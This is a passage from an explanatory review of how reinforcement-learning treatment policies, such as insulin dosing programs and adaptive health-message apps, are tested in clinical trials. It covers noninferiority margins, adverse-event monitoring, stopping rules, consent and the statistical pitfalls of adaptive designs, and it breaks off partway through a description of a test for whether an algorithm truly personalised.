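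The randomised trial wasn't a follow-up to the RL-DITR study either. Its researchers screened patients from October 2021 to September 2022, starting before the first RL-DITR patient enrolled and finishing a year before the RL-DITR results came out. The trial shows that computer advice on insulin can work in these wards, but not that RL-DITR's advice is good.

Patients in both groups got insulin for five days after a one-day run-in. The main outcome was the share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. It averaged 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the doctors, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0).

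### What noninferiority means

The trial was designed to test whether iNCDSS was worse than the doctors by more than an agreed amount, not whether it was better. This is called a noninferiority trial, and the agreed amount, the noninferiority margin, was 6 percentage points. iNCDSS met this standard because the lower end of the confidence interval, −2.7, was above −6. The trial did not show that iNCDSS was better, because the interval included zero.

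Six percentage points is 86 minutes a day in the target range. The article and the protocol give no clinical reason for choosing that figure, and some patients might object to losing that much time. The confidence interval is more informative than the fact that the trial passed the test, because it indicates that a loss of more than about 39 minutes a day is unlikely.

The result was closer to failure than it looks. The team had planned for a standard deviation of 12 points between patients, but it was about 16.6, which widened the confidence interval. With an interval that wide, iNCDSS would have failed if its patients had averaged just 1 point less time in range than the doctors' patients.

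Anything that makes two groups more alike also makes it easier to show noninferiority. Doctors adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so overruled advice did little to make the two groups' care more alike. But doctors chose the starting regimen in both groups, everyone received standard hospital meals, and the program had learned to copy senior doctors, so a large difference between the groups after five days would have been surprising.

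### Noninferior glucose control is not proof of safety

Time in range doesn't distinguish glucose that is too high from glucose that is too low. Suppose one patient spends 20% of the day above the range, and another spends 15% above it and 5% below. Both are in range 80% of the time, but the second is in much more danger. A program could therefore match the doctors on time in range, the main outcome, and still cause more hypoglycaemia.

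Ying and colleagues also measured low glucose, though they set no noninferiority margin for it.

| Outcome | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 3.0 to 3.9 mmol/L | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Time below 3.0 mmol/L | Median 0% | Median 0% | −0.2 points (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 | None |

These are the most useful safety data from either trial. They suggest that iNCDSS is unlikely to add more than about 26 minutes a day of mildly low glucose, or about 6 minutes a day below 3.0 mmol/L. But these figures are averages, so a single long episode in one patient would barely change them.

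The number of patients with a finger-prick reading below 3.0 mmol/L did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 75 patients in each, this is weak reassurance. If the rate was 5% among the doctors' patients, it would have had to be about 20% with iNCDSS for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For severe hypoglycaemia, no events in 75 patients leaves an upper bound of 3.9% on the true rate.

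The iNCDSS group also received less insulin, a median of 27.2 units a day compared with 30.2. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the doses patients were taking at the start, so it may not mean that the program was more cautious.

A better trial would set two margins, one for time in range and another for time below it. In the published figures, time between 3.0 and 3.9 mmol/L had a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points. If the program and the doctors are really equal, a trial with 80% power would need about 87 patients in each group to rule out an increase of 2 points (29 minutes a day), and about 350 to rule out an increase of 1 point. Both numbers are far smaller than a trial of severe hypoglycaemia would need, but time spent slightly too low is only a proxy for severe lows, which the trial must still count separately.

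### Small trials of different programs do not add up

Other groups have run randomised trials of AI for insulin dosing, but combining them may not give a safety record for reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers seven such trials, found in a search up to July 2026. None reported severe hypoglycaemia that the researchers attributed to the AI. The seven include the iNCDSS trial but no trial of RL-DITR, and the review does not describe any of the systems as reinforcement learning.

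Several of the trials were very small. One tested an automated insulin pump on six adults for a week, and seeing no events in six people is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Another tested a different pump program on 15 adults in a hotel, for 20 hours at a time. Pooling the patients would lower the upper limit on the event rate, but that limit would apply to a mixture of pump controllers, dose calculators and a voice assistant. The safety of a voice assistant is not evidence that a hospital dosing policy is safe. Rodrigues and colleagues rightly call for larger and longer trials, and they rated only one of the seven trials as having a low risk of bias.

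Newer reinforcement learning systems for insulin have not filled the gap. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained one such system, GLUCOSE, on the records of 5,228 patients to choose insulin doses for the first day after heart surgery (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*). They then compared its doses with those of endocrinologists, intensive-care doctors and nurse practitioners for 20 past patients. Expert reviewers rated its plans at least as highly as the clinicians', but no patient received its doses.

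GLUCOSE's recommended doses differed most from those the treating clinicians gave when glucose was about 7.8 mmol/L. In those cases, clinicians in the main test data gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin, while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Lower doses could prevent some episodes of low glucose, or could let glucose rise too far in patients under the stress of surgery.

Testing whether GLUCOSE reduces mild hypoglycaemia would take fewer patients than testing whether it reduces severe hypoglycaemia, because mild hypoglycaemia is common after heart surgery. In the hospital whose records Desman and colleagues used to train GLUCOSE, 7.6% of patients had at least one blood glucose reading below 3.9 mmol/L. If GLUCOSE halved that rate, a trial with about 580 patients in each group would have 80% power to detect the difference.

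## Who watches for harm, and when is the policy stopped?

A small trial with no serious events can rule out only common harms, so researchers also have to notice harm as it happens and act quickly. With an online policy, the treatment may already have changed by the time anyone counts the events.

### Who sees what

The lead investigator is responsible for participants' day-to-day safety, which includes making sure that staff ask about harms, treat them and report the serious ones. An ethics board approves the protocol and consent form before anyone enrols, then reviews reports of harm and proposed changes. A data and safety monitoring board, a group of experts usually independent of the trial team, examines the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial. Its members may see comparisons between treatment groups that the investigator does not.

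When a program updates its policy every week, each group watching for harm may miss part of a problem. Suppose an insulin policy starts to recommend 2 more units for patients with weak kidneys. A doctor treating one of them sees one dose that looks slightly high. The engineers can see that the policy has shifted, but may not hear about a patient's low glucose. A monitoring board that meets every three months gets the full count of events, but by then the program has replaced its policy about 13 times. The ethics board approved the learning procedure but never sees the policies that procedure produces.

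A weekly report combining these views would help. It could list adverse events by policy version and compare the new policy's recommendations for a fixed set of imaginary patients with those from the week before.

Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a bandit trial needs a written protocol for monitoring the algorithm as well as the usual one for monitoring data. In their salt-reduction trial, software produced a report on every participant each time the algorithm ran, and an analyst read the reports for errors. That was manageable because the algorithm updated only twice per person. If Oralytics had produced one report per person per week, an analyst would have had about 790 to read.

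### What counts as an adverse event

An adverse event is any unfavourable outcome during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability. A protocol has to specify which events these definitions cover for each kind of policy.

| Policy | Serious events | Lesser harms to count | Warning signs before anyone is hurt |
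|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | An injury from acting on a prompt, or from reading one while driving | Distress, annoyance, leaving the app | Someone gets a prompt at every decision time, or none |
| Insulin | Severe hypoglycaemia, or very high glucose that needs emergency treatment | Any reading below 3.0 mmol/L | A dose increase after a low reading |
| Vasopressor | Death, loss of blood flow to the fingers or gut, a dangerous heart rhythm | A brief irregular heartbeat, blood pressure above target | A high dose when blood pressure is already high |

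Messages rarely cause serious events, so a message trial that counted only those would nearly always look safe. Trella and colleagues are more concerned that too many prompts will burden people until they ignore the messages or drop out, and that the software could drain a phone's battery or fill its storage.

For insulin, how much harm a trial records depends heavily on its blood glucose threshold. The RL-DITR trial set its limit at 2.2 mmol/L, so it would not have counted a patient whose glucose fell to 2.5 and who recovered without help after drinking juice, although diabetes specialists generally treat anything below 3.0 as important.

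In septic shock, serious events are so common that simply counting them is a poor way to tell whether the policy is causing harm. If 30% of patients die under ordinary care, we would expect 15 deaths in a trial of 50. A rule to pause at 22 deaths would pause the trial about 2.5% of the time if the policy had no effect on mortality, but only about a third of the time if the policy raised mortality to 40%. A sepsis trial therefore needs a control group treated over the same period. It should also count events that are more specific to the drug, such as loss of blood flow to the fingers.

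When a policy chooses some actions at random, comparing what follows them can help show whether the policy caused an event. If exercise prompts cause falls, people should fall more often after a prompt than at similar times when the program randomly chose not to send one. To make this comparison, staff need to record when each event happened and link it to the program's last action before it and the policy version in use.

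*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found that only 2 of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and those two relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it.

### Stopping for one patient, the policy or the trial

A protocol needs separate rules for taking one patient off the policy, suspending the policy for everyone and stopping the trial. For insulin they might look like this:

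| What stops | Possible trigger | Who decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's use of the policy | A reading below 3.0 mmol/L, or the patient's request | The treating doctor, at once | The doctor takes over dosing, and staff keep following the patient up |
| The policy | Dangerous recommendations above an agreed rate, whether or not doctors followed them | The investigator, the same day | Everyone moves to the hospital's ordinary protocol, and learning stops |
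| The trial | Too many serious events | The sponsor, on the monitoring board's advice | No new patients start while the board reviews the events |

SPIRIT 2013, the general checklist for trial protocols, has one item on stopping or changing a participant's treatment and another on stopping the whole trial. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the checklist with additions for AI. Neither the checklist nor the additions include a rule for suspending a policy, so a team has to write its own.

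The stopping rule should depend on the policy's recommendations as well as injuries, since doctors may be blocking dangerous doses before patients receive them. For sepsis, a team could count how often the policy recommends one of the hazardous actions that Festor and colleagues defined. The original AI Clinician would have recommended one at about 2% of time points, so the limit would have to be a rate rather than a single case.

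A team that suspects the latest update is faulty can go back to an earlier version, provided it has saved every policy along with the data and code that produced it, as Trella and colleagues advise. If bad data entered the program three weeks ago, the team has to restore a version from before then. For a vasopressor, the team also has to plan how a clinician will take over. The drug must keep running when the program is switched off, so the clinician starts at the current dose and adjusts it from there.

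### Four events among the first 50 patients

Suppose a team expects serious events in 2% of patients and will pause the trial if four of the first 50 have one. If each patient has a probability p of an event, the chance of a pause is

P(pause) = 1 − Σₖ C(50, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 50. With p = 0.02, the chances of zero, one, two and three events are 0.364, 0.372, 0.186 and 0.061. They add up to 0.982, so the rule triggers wrongly about 1.8% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the same four chances add up to only 0.25, and the rule triggers 75% of the time.

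| Pause at | True rate 2% (as expected) | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 events | 7.8% | 46% | 89% |
| 4 events | 1.8% | 24% | 75% |
| 5 events | 0.3% | 10% | 57% |

The middle column shows that a rule of pausing after four events will usually let the trial continue even if the policy causes serious events at two and a half times the expected rate. A rule of three is better where a pause would cause little disruption, for instance if the board can review the cases within a week.

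The team can pause as soon as the fourth event occurs, without waiting for the fiftieth patient. This leaves these probabilities unchanged because the count can only go up. The team can also add an earlier check, such as pausing if two of the first ten patients have an event. Using both rules raises the chance of a wrong pause from 1.8% to 3.1%. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a pause by the tenth patient is then 26%.

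### What staggered enrolment adds

The rule gives much less protection if all 50 patients start on the same day. At a true rate of 10%, about five of them will have an event, and by the fourth event most patients will already have had the treatment. If patients instead start in groups of five, and each group finishes its five days of insulin before the next begins, the team can stop between groups. At the same 10% rate, it will then treat about 37 patients on average, of whom 3.7 will have an event. The gain is larger for a more dangerous policy. At a true rate of 30%, the trial will stop after about 15 patients on average, with fewer than five events instead of the 15 expected if all 50 started together.

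This works only if harm appears before the next group starts. In Oralytics, about 25 people had started before the first five finished their ten weeks.

With an online policy, later patients also get a different treatment from earlier ones. Suppose the first 30 patients have a 2% risk, and then an update raises it to 10% for the last 20. The four-event rule triggers only 26% of the time, because it allows for 50 patients but only 20 faced the higher risk. A rule that restarts the count at the update and pauses at two events among the last 20 patients would trigger 61% of the time. If the update left the risk at 2%, this rule would trigger wrongly about 6% of the time.

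If the program updates every week, no version treats enough new patients for a count like this, so the team has to watch more frequent events, such as mildly low glucose and unusual doses. The calculations also assume that events in different patients are independent, but one bad update can affect everyone on the same day. Two serious events in one week should therefore lead to a review, even if the total is still below four.

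### Repairing an algorithm during a registered trial

The US National Institutes of Health requires advance registration of the trials it funds. Trella and colleagues count the learning algorithm as part of the registered design. They therefore wanted Oralytics to be autonomous, meaning it could run for the whole trial with as few unplanned changes as possible, so that others could replicate the trial. Limiting changes also reduces the risk that staff who see the results coming in will adjust the program, perhaps without meaning to, until the results look good.

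MiWaves, the cannabis trial, illustrates the case for intervening. When one participant received the decision meant for another, engineers changed both the main controller and the RL service within a day. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, the cloud computer also ran low on memory twice, which crashed the algorithm and its database. The team added memory and an automatic alert, then added more memory when the alert later went off. Leaving these faults alone would have had no scientific value, because the trial was not designed to test their effects.

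Those repairs restored the registered procedure without changing it. A program may also run exactly as written and still harm people, perhaps because its reward gives too little weight to low glucose. This case is difficult because correcting the reward changes the treatment.

A protocol can reconcile the two aims by specifying in advance the change, what triggers it and who authorises it. For example, if more than 2% of glucose readings in any week fall below 3.0 mmol/L, the largest permitted dose increase might drop from 20% to 10% until the monitoring board meets. The change is then part of the registered treatment, and another team could repeat it. The fallback methods in Oralytics follow the same principle, as do the plans that regulators accept for updates to approved software.

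No team can foresee every fault, so the trial plan can include a response to unforeseen ones. The team can switch everyone to the fallback, ask the ethics board to approve an amendment, and analyse participants who join after the change as a separate stage. In a small study, this leaves few participants in each stage, since a change halfway through a pilot of 80 people splits them into two groups of 40.

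Whether a policy should keep running after a fault also depends on whether anyone knows the cause. After each of the three database failures in Oralytics, engineers restarted the database and watched it for a week, but by autumn 2024 they still did not know why the failures had happened. Carrying on was reasonable for toothbrushing prompts, but after an unexplained fault in an insulin program, the policy should stay off until engineers have found the cause.

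### What participants should know

Consent forms usually describe a fixed treatment. With an online policy, nobody can tell participants in advance which decisions they will get, but the form can describe the procedure and its limits. For Oralytics, the form might explain that a computer program decides whether to send a message, and that even when the program predicts that a message will help, there is at least a one in five chance that it will not send one.

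Participants should also know that the program will use their data in decisions about other people, and that it may treat them differently next month because of what it learns from other people's data. They need to know who reads their data and how soon. Weekly updates within the procedure they agreed to don't require new consent, but changing the reward or widening the dose limit may.

Withdrawal is more complicated than in a drug trial. A program that refits its model to the full history every Sunday can leave out a person's data from then on, but this cannot undo decisions it has already made about others. A pilot's consent form should also cover the use of data to build later versions, since the main Oralytics trial began with a policy based on data from nine pilot participants.

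Patients in septic shock are often too ill to consent, so a relative or another authorised person may have to decide for them. XP2, Imperial College London's planned bedside study of the AI Clinician, would have included eligible patients unless they had opted out of the use of their data for research, while doctors could decline to take part. Such an opt-out is reasonable for a study that only reads records. Once a doctor can change a dose after seeing the recommendation, the policy can affect treatment, which permission to use data does not cover.

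### What the guidelines require, and where they fall short

Three reporting guidelines for health AI cover successive stages of testing. They specify what to report, not how to run a trial, but a team is more likely to make a safety plan if it has to describe one.

| Guideline | Used for | Main points on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Reports of early tests with patients or clinicians | Safety, how people use the system, and preparation for larger trials |
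| SPIRIT-AI | Trial protocols | The version of the algorithm, what happens when data are poor or missing, and plans to find and analyse errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of completed randomised trials | The version used, whether and why it changed during the trial, and the errors found |

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* also lists proof of clinical utility among DECIDE-AI's main concerns. DECIDE-AI covers systems that advise someone, usually a clinician, so it suits insulin and sepsis dosing better than an app that sends messages by itself.

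SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to SPIRIT 2013. Cruz Rivera and colleagues consulted 103 people and then held a meeting of 31, where an item needed 80% of the vote to be included. The item on poor or missing data got 73% at first, then 97% after the group reworded it. It is especially important for online policies, because bad data can affect later decisions as well as the present one.

Both SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI leave out systems that keep learning. The experts discussed these systems at their January 2020 meeting and decided that the field was too young and had no "tangible examples in healthcare applications". But a 2017 trial by Yom-Tov and colleagues, cited by Trella and colleagues, had already tested a program that learned during use how to encourage people with diabetes to exercise. The search for existing trials had used the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep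 learning", but not "reinforcement learning". A follow-up article, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, acknowledged that the guidelines did not yet cover adaptive algorithms but described this as unlikely to cause problems for the time being. An October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, still refers researchers to the same guidelines.

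Teams can adapt them. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* explains that the item on versions covers what changed between versions and why. An online trial may have 40 policies, so its report should give the version of the learning procedure, list every change to the code, and make the weekly policies available in a file. "Performance error" also needs a new definition. Both guidelines define it as a failure to perform as expected, but a program that explores deliberately chooses some actions that look worse. In Oralytics, sending an unpromising prompt with probability 0.2 is not an error, but using a probability of 0.1 is.

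*MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a published protocol for an online policy. The MoveMentor app encourages inactive office workers in Australia to exercise. A contextual bandit chooses the timing and content of the app's messages and learns to favour those after which people are more active. The trial was to randomise 198 adults to the app or to no treatment for six months.

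The protocol follows the general SPIRIT guidelines. Staff do not expect adverse events but will report any to the university's ethics committee immediately, and they will seek its approval before amending the protocol. The investigators monitor the data without a separate committee because the study is small. SPIRIT 2013 allows this if the team explains why. The arrangement is probably acceptable for an exercise app, but low risk would be a better reason than small size, since a small trial of a dangerous treatment would still need independent monitoring.

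Harms may be harder to detect than to report. Staff never meet participants, and the main assessments are three months apart, so unless someone asks in between, an injury in the second week could go unnoticed until the third month. Participants may first mention it to the app's chatbot, whose answers are written by Google's Gemini language model. The protocol's example of a chatbot question comes from someone with calf muscle pain who wants to stay active. Calf pain is usually a strain but can be a blood clot, so a trial like this needs a way to pass such messages to a person. The bandit would not detect the problem, because extra activity on an injured leg would register as a success.

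## How can one tell whether the policy learned, and whether it helped?

Monitoring lets researchers stop a policy that hurts people, but a harmless policy may still do no good. Suppose the participants in a trial walk more after three months with an app that learns when to send messages. The messages may have worked regardless of what the app learned, the app's learning may have made them work better, or the participants may have walked more because spring arrived. Separating these explanations requires answering three questions, each of which needs its own study design.

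| Question | Design | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intervention work? | A trial that compares the whole system with usual care | Whether the learning contributed |
| Does adapting add anything? | A trial in which one group gets the algorithm's choices and another gets random choices from the same options | What the algorithm learned, and for whom |
| Did this algorithm learn something real? | A micro-randomised trial, in which the program randomises every decision with a known probability | Whether what it learned improved anyone's health |

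Whether a policy learned and whether it helped are separate questions. The insulin program iNCDSS matched senior doctors without any reinforcement learning, so success against usual care does not show that a system needs to learn. If random messages work as well as those the policy chooses, a hospital can use the random ones, which are cheaper to run and much easier to check.

### What a micro-randomised trial measures

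The first HeartSteps trial is a simple example, because no algorithm learned while it ran. For 42 days, the app re-randomised 44 sedentary adults at each decision time, sending a suggestion to walk or to sit less with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The team compared step counts in the 30 minutes after a suggestion with those after no suggestion. According to Gazi and colleagues, the team also examined how the effect changed over time, and then used the data to design the learning algorithm for the next version.

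Because each person supplies many comparisons, this design can detect small effects with few people. Oralytics has usable data on 72 participants and 10,080 decisions. If the program sent prompts at 30% of those decisions, and brushing varied from session to session as much as the designers assumed, the trial had 80% power to detect an average gain of about 4 seconds. A trial that gave the app to 36 people and withheld it from 36 others would have had the same power only for gains of about 26 seconds or more, assuming people's average brushing times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds.

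However, the micro-randomised trial estimates only the effect of sending a prompt now to someone who already uses the app. Suppose the app irritates people so much that they brush for 10 seconds less at every session, but a prompt recovers 4 of those seconds. The trial would show that prompts help, although people would brush for longer without the app. Only a comparison with people who don't have the app would show this loss.

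### DIAMANTE and its random arm

DIAMANTE tested text messages that encouraged walking in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. It ran for 24 weeks per person and had three groups. The control group got one message a week asking about mood. The random group also got daily messages drawn at random from a bank of step feedback and motivational messages. For the adaptive group, a contextual bandit chose the types of message and the time of day. Participants' own phones counted their steps.

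The team planned for 276 participants and recruited 195. It excluded 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, and 14 whose step data were insufficient or implausible. That left 168, or 86% of those recruited. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* reports the results as a straight line fitted to each group's daily steps. The end points and rises in this table come from those lines.

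| | Control | Random messages | Adaptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Average days of missing data, out of 168 | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Daily steps at the start | 3,480 | 3,698 | 3,197 |
| Daily steps at the end | 3,616 | 3,757 | 3,803 |
| Rise over 24 weeks | 136 (3.9%) | 59 (1.6%) | 606 (19%) |

In the adaptive group, daily steps rose by 3.6 with each day of the trial (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 4.8). This increase was 3.3 steps per day larger than in the random group (1.6 to 4.9) and 2.8 larger than in the control group (1.1 to 4.5).

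People who got random daily texts improved no more than people who got one text a week about their mood, so daily texting alone does not explain the adaptive group's gain. If that gain is real, it must come from how the program chose messages, how often it sent them or when.

Overall, though, the program's choices weren't very different from random ones. The adaptive group's mix of motivational messages differed from the random group's in only about a fifth of cases, and its mix of feedback messages in about a seventh. The biggest difference was that the program seldom chose to send nothing, so the adaptive group got about 1.85 messages a day and the random group 1.56. A fixed rule of always sending both messages might have done as well. But going from almost no texts to 1.56 a day had no visible effect, so a further 0.3 a day seems unlikely to explain much. The program may also have matched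 messages to people in ways that the overall percentages don't show.

The groups' different starting levels are a more serious problem. The adaptive group ended only 46 steps a day above the random group, and its large rise comes mostly from starting 500 steps lower. Over the whole 24 weeks, its fitted average was the lowest of the three groups. The differences at the start were not statistically significant, but regression to the mean could still have produced part of the rise.

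The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. The statistical model gave each person their own starting level but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. Some people walk more as the months pass and others less, and ignoring this variation overstates how much evidence 168 days of data from one person provide about the group's trend.

The advantage was clearest among the 63 people recruited through public clinics in San Francisco, where the adaptive group's steps rose by 31%. Among the 105 recruited online, the adaptive group's trend did not differ significantly from either other group's. DIAMANTE was a test of the right question about adapting, but its evidence is weaker than the headline figure of 19% suggests.

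### REINFORCE and the wide variation in pill-taking

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, a trial of text messages about taking diabetes tablets. It enrolled 60 patients in Boston whose blood sugar was above target. For six months, 29 got daily texts, while 31 got only an introductory text and occasional reminders to connect their equipment. All the patients used pill bottles with electronic caps that recorded each opening. One patient in the message group and three in the control group did not complete the trial, but the main analysis included all 60.

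Each day, a contextual bandit used the pill-bottle data to choose the content of the next text message. It could frame the message positively or negatively, report how many days the patient had taken the tablets that week, mention loved ones, give a reminder or information, and ask a question for reflection. The reward was the share of the day's doses taken.

Average adherence was 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. The standard deviations were about 30 points in both groups, so a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 22. Adjusting for differences between the patients at the start raised the estimate to 13.6 points (1.7 to 27.1, p = 0.047). The printed lower limit looks wrong, since the estimate, upper limit and p-value together imply one of about 0.2.

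The team had expected a standard deviation of 12.5 points, in which case about 25 patients in each group would give 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the trial needed about 140 in each group for the same power. Adjusting for patients' characteristics is legitimate, and here the message group had less education and more patients on several diabetes drugs. But when adjustment doubles an effect in 60 people and takes it just past the usual threshold of statistical significance, the result depends heavily on the choice of adjustments.

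The subgroup results support the same conclusion. Among the 34 patients with less severely raised blood sugar, the messages appeared to improve adherence by 33.6 points (the abstract gives 36.6). If the average gain across all 60 patients was 13.6 points, the messages would have to have reduced adherence by about 13 points in the other 26. More likely, both figures are mostly noise.

REINFORCE also had no group that received generic or random texts, so Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show what personalising the messages added. But they argue that the program learned, because message content explained a growing share of the day-to-day variation in adherence, eventually over 40%.

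That pattern could appear even if no message had any effect. Suppose half the patients nearly always take their tablets and the other half often forget. If the program ends up sending one kind of message to the first half and another kind to the second, the kind of message will predict adherence very well. When it chose the text, the program also had data on whether the patient had already taken that day's medicine. Reporting patients' recent record therefore may not have raised adherence, even though they took 91% of doses on days when the text included that report and about 76% on days with most other elements.

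### A much larger trial found a smaller gain

PEARL, run mainly by researchers at Google, is the largest test so far of whether adapting helps. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomised 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got messages from the same bank of 155, which were chosen at random in one group, by a fixed rule in the second, and by a reinforcement learning program in the third. The fixed rule used each person's answers to a questionnaire about what kept them from exercising. The table shows how the groups differed in their change in daily steps from before the trial.

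| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RL against no messages | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.012) |
| RL against random messages | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| RL against the fixed rule | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| Random messages against no messages | +78 (p = 0.33) | +63 (adjusted p = 0.60) |

As in DIAMANTE, random messages did little. In the first month the program's choices were clearly better than random ones, which is the best evidence yet that adapting can help. But the main analysis covered the second month, and none of its four planned comparisons was significant. In the fourth, which compared the fixed rule with random messages, the difference was 12 steps. The abstract reports the first-month results and the second-month comparison with sending no messages, which was not one of the four.

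The second-month gain over random messages has a 95% confidence interval of −15 to 309 steps, and even 300 steps is only about three minutes of walking. The gain may have faded as the messages lost their novelty, or it may have persisted in a trial too small to confirm it. Detecting a gain of 147 steps with 80% power would have required nearly 5,000 analysed people in each group, about two and a half times as many as the trial had.

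Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 people, 57% of those they randomised, because they required step data from every month and proof that participants were inactive enough at the start. They kept 55% of the group without messages and 59% of the RL group. The difference is small, but selecting participants by what they did after randomisation can make the groups less comparable.

PEARL also shows why a rise over time is weak evidence that a policy helped. The average before the trial was about 5,600 steps a day, and the group that got no messages averaged 6,050 in the first month.

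PEARL's figures also give a rough check on DIAMANTE. PEARL's comparison of RL with random messages had a standard error of 83 steps in the second month, with almost 2,000 people in each group. With groups of 55 or 56, as in DIAMANTE, the standard error would have been about 490 steps. The adaptive group's advantage in DIAMANTE, a rise of 606 steps against 59, is only slightly larger than that. The two trials had different participants and counted steps differently, but the comparison supports the suspicion that DIAMANTE's published intervals are too narrow.

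### Comparing treatments, and comparing people with themselves

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) set out the protocol for a randomised trial of chronic pain therapy guided by reinforcement learning, funded by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. It was a comparative effectiveness trial, which compares treatments doctors could choose between. This helps a health service decide which programme to buy, but a difference between two whole programmes does not show how much the learning contributed.

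Another option is a crossover trial, in which each person tries both versions. Over 12 weeks, Doherty (2024) alternated 62 healthy adults weekly between generic exercise sessions and sessions chosen by an RL program. The outcome was satisfaction after each session. Comparing people with themselves removes from the comparison the differences between people that made REINFORCE so imprecise.

In *Designing and evaluating an online reinforcement learning agent for physical exercise recommendations*, Meier, Ensari and Konigorski (2023) propose the same idea for individual patients with pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. After a week of recording pain and exercise, each patient would spend two weeks on standard exercise advice and two on advice from a bandit, in random order. So far they have tested the bandit only in simulations.

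Their design has two weaknesses that any crossover trial of a learning program may share. Exercise can reduce pain well after the session, so benefits from the first fortnight may show up in the second. The program also learns from data collected before its own fortnight. Patients who start with standard advice give it two extra weeks of data, and they later test a better-informed program than patients who start with the program. It makes only 14 decisions in its own fortnight, so the extra data could matter.

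*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a trial that is due to enrol 150 patients in cardiac rehabilitation and follow each for about 36 weeks. Researchers will randomly assign patients to have RL switched on or off and, separately, to have a component on intrinsic motivation switched on or off. For a week before it starts learning, the program will send activity suggestions with a probability of 0.5, which provides some data that its earlier choices did not influence. With about 75 patients in each comparison group, the trial will have 80% power to detect only fairly large effects, of almost half a standard deviation or more.

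### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

Textbook methods assume that the results so far do not affect which data come next. A learning program breaks this assumption by design. Suppose a message gets someone to walk half the time. The program sends it once, then sends it again with probability 0.8 if it worked and 0.2 if it did not. If an analyst calculates the success rate in the usual way, as successes divided by messages sent, the estimates average 42.5% over many such trials, below the true rate of 50%.

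The error arises because the program usually stops collecting data after a failure, even one due to chance, so the estimate stays at zero. After a success, it usually tries again, and the second result often lowers the estimate.

This bias shrinks with more data, but the confidence interval can still be wrong. When two actions are equally good, the program may favour one in one run and the other in the next, and the estimates then don't follow the bell-shaped distribution that ordinary intervals assume.

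Pooling also links participants' outcomes, and even a weak link matters because it connects every pair of people. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two of 79 participants would raise the variance of the average by 78%, making a correct confidence interval a third wider than the ordinary one.

Gazi and colleagues describe methods that widen the intervals correctly when the policy changes smoothly with the data, as it does in Oralytics. They consider the problem unsolved for many other algorithms, including those that combine a shared model with adjustments for each person. The problem also affects trials with a separate control group. In REINFORCE, the program learned from its patients as a group as well as individually, so the trial contained only one run of the learning process, however many patients it had.

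### What recorded probabilities allow

If the program records the probability of each choice, the analyst can remove the bias in the walking example with inverse-probability weights. A second message counts 1.25 times if it followed a success and five times if it followed a failure, and the analyst divides the weighted successes by the two opportunities to send a message. The average is then exactly 50%, because the few second messages sent after a failure are weighted to represent the many that were not sent.

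Analysts can also use the same records to answer questions that nobody thought of before the trial. For example, they could use the Oralytics log to estimate how people would have brushed at the next session if the app had sent prompts only in the evening. Confounding makes hospital records much less suitable for this.

This works only if every action had some chance of being chosen. Long-term effects are also hard to estimate, because multiplying weights over many decisions makes the estimates as unstable as those from sepsis records. To find out what a policy does over months, researchers still need to give it to some people and not others.

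### Rerunning the trial with prompts that do nothing

If an algorithm's estimate of how much a prompt helps climbs steadily through the trial, it looks as if the program has discovered something. But an algorithm that acts at random and then learns from its own actions can produce convincing trends by chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this:

1. Fit a model of each participant's behaviour to the data from the real trial.
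2. Change the model so that a prompt has no effect, either at all or in one particular state.
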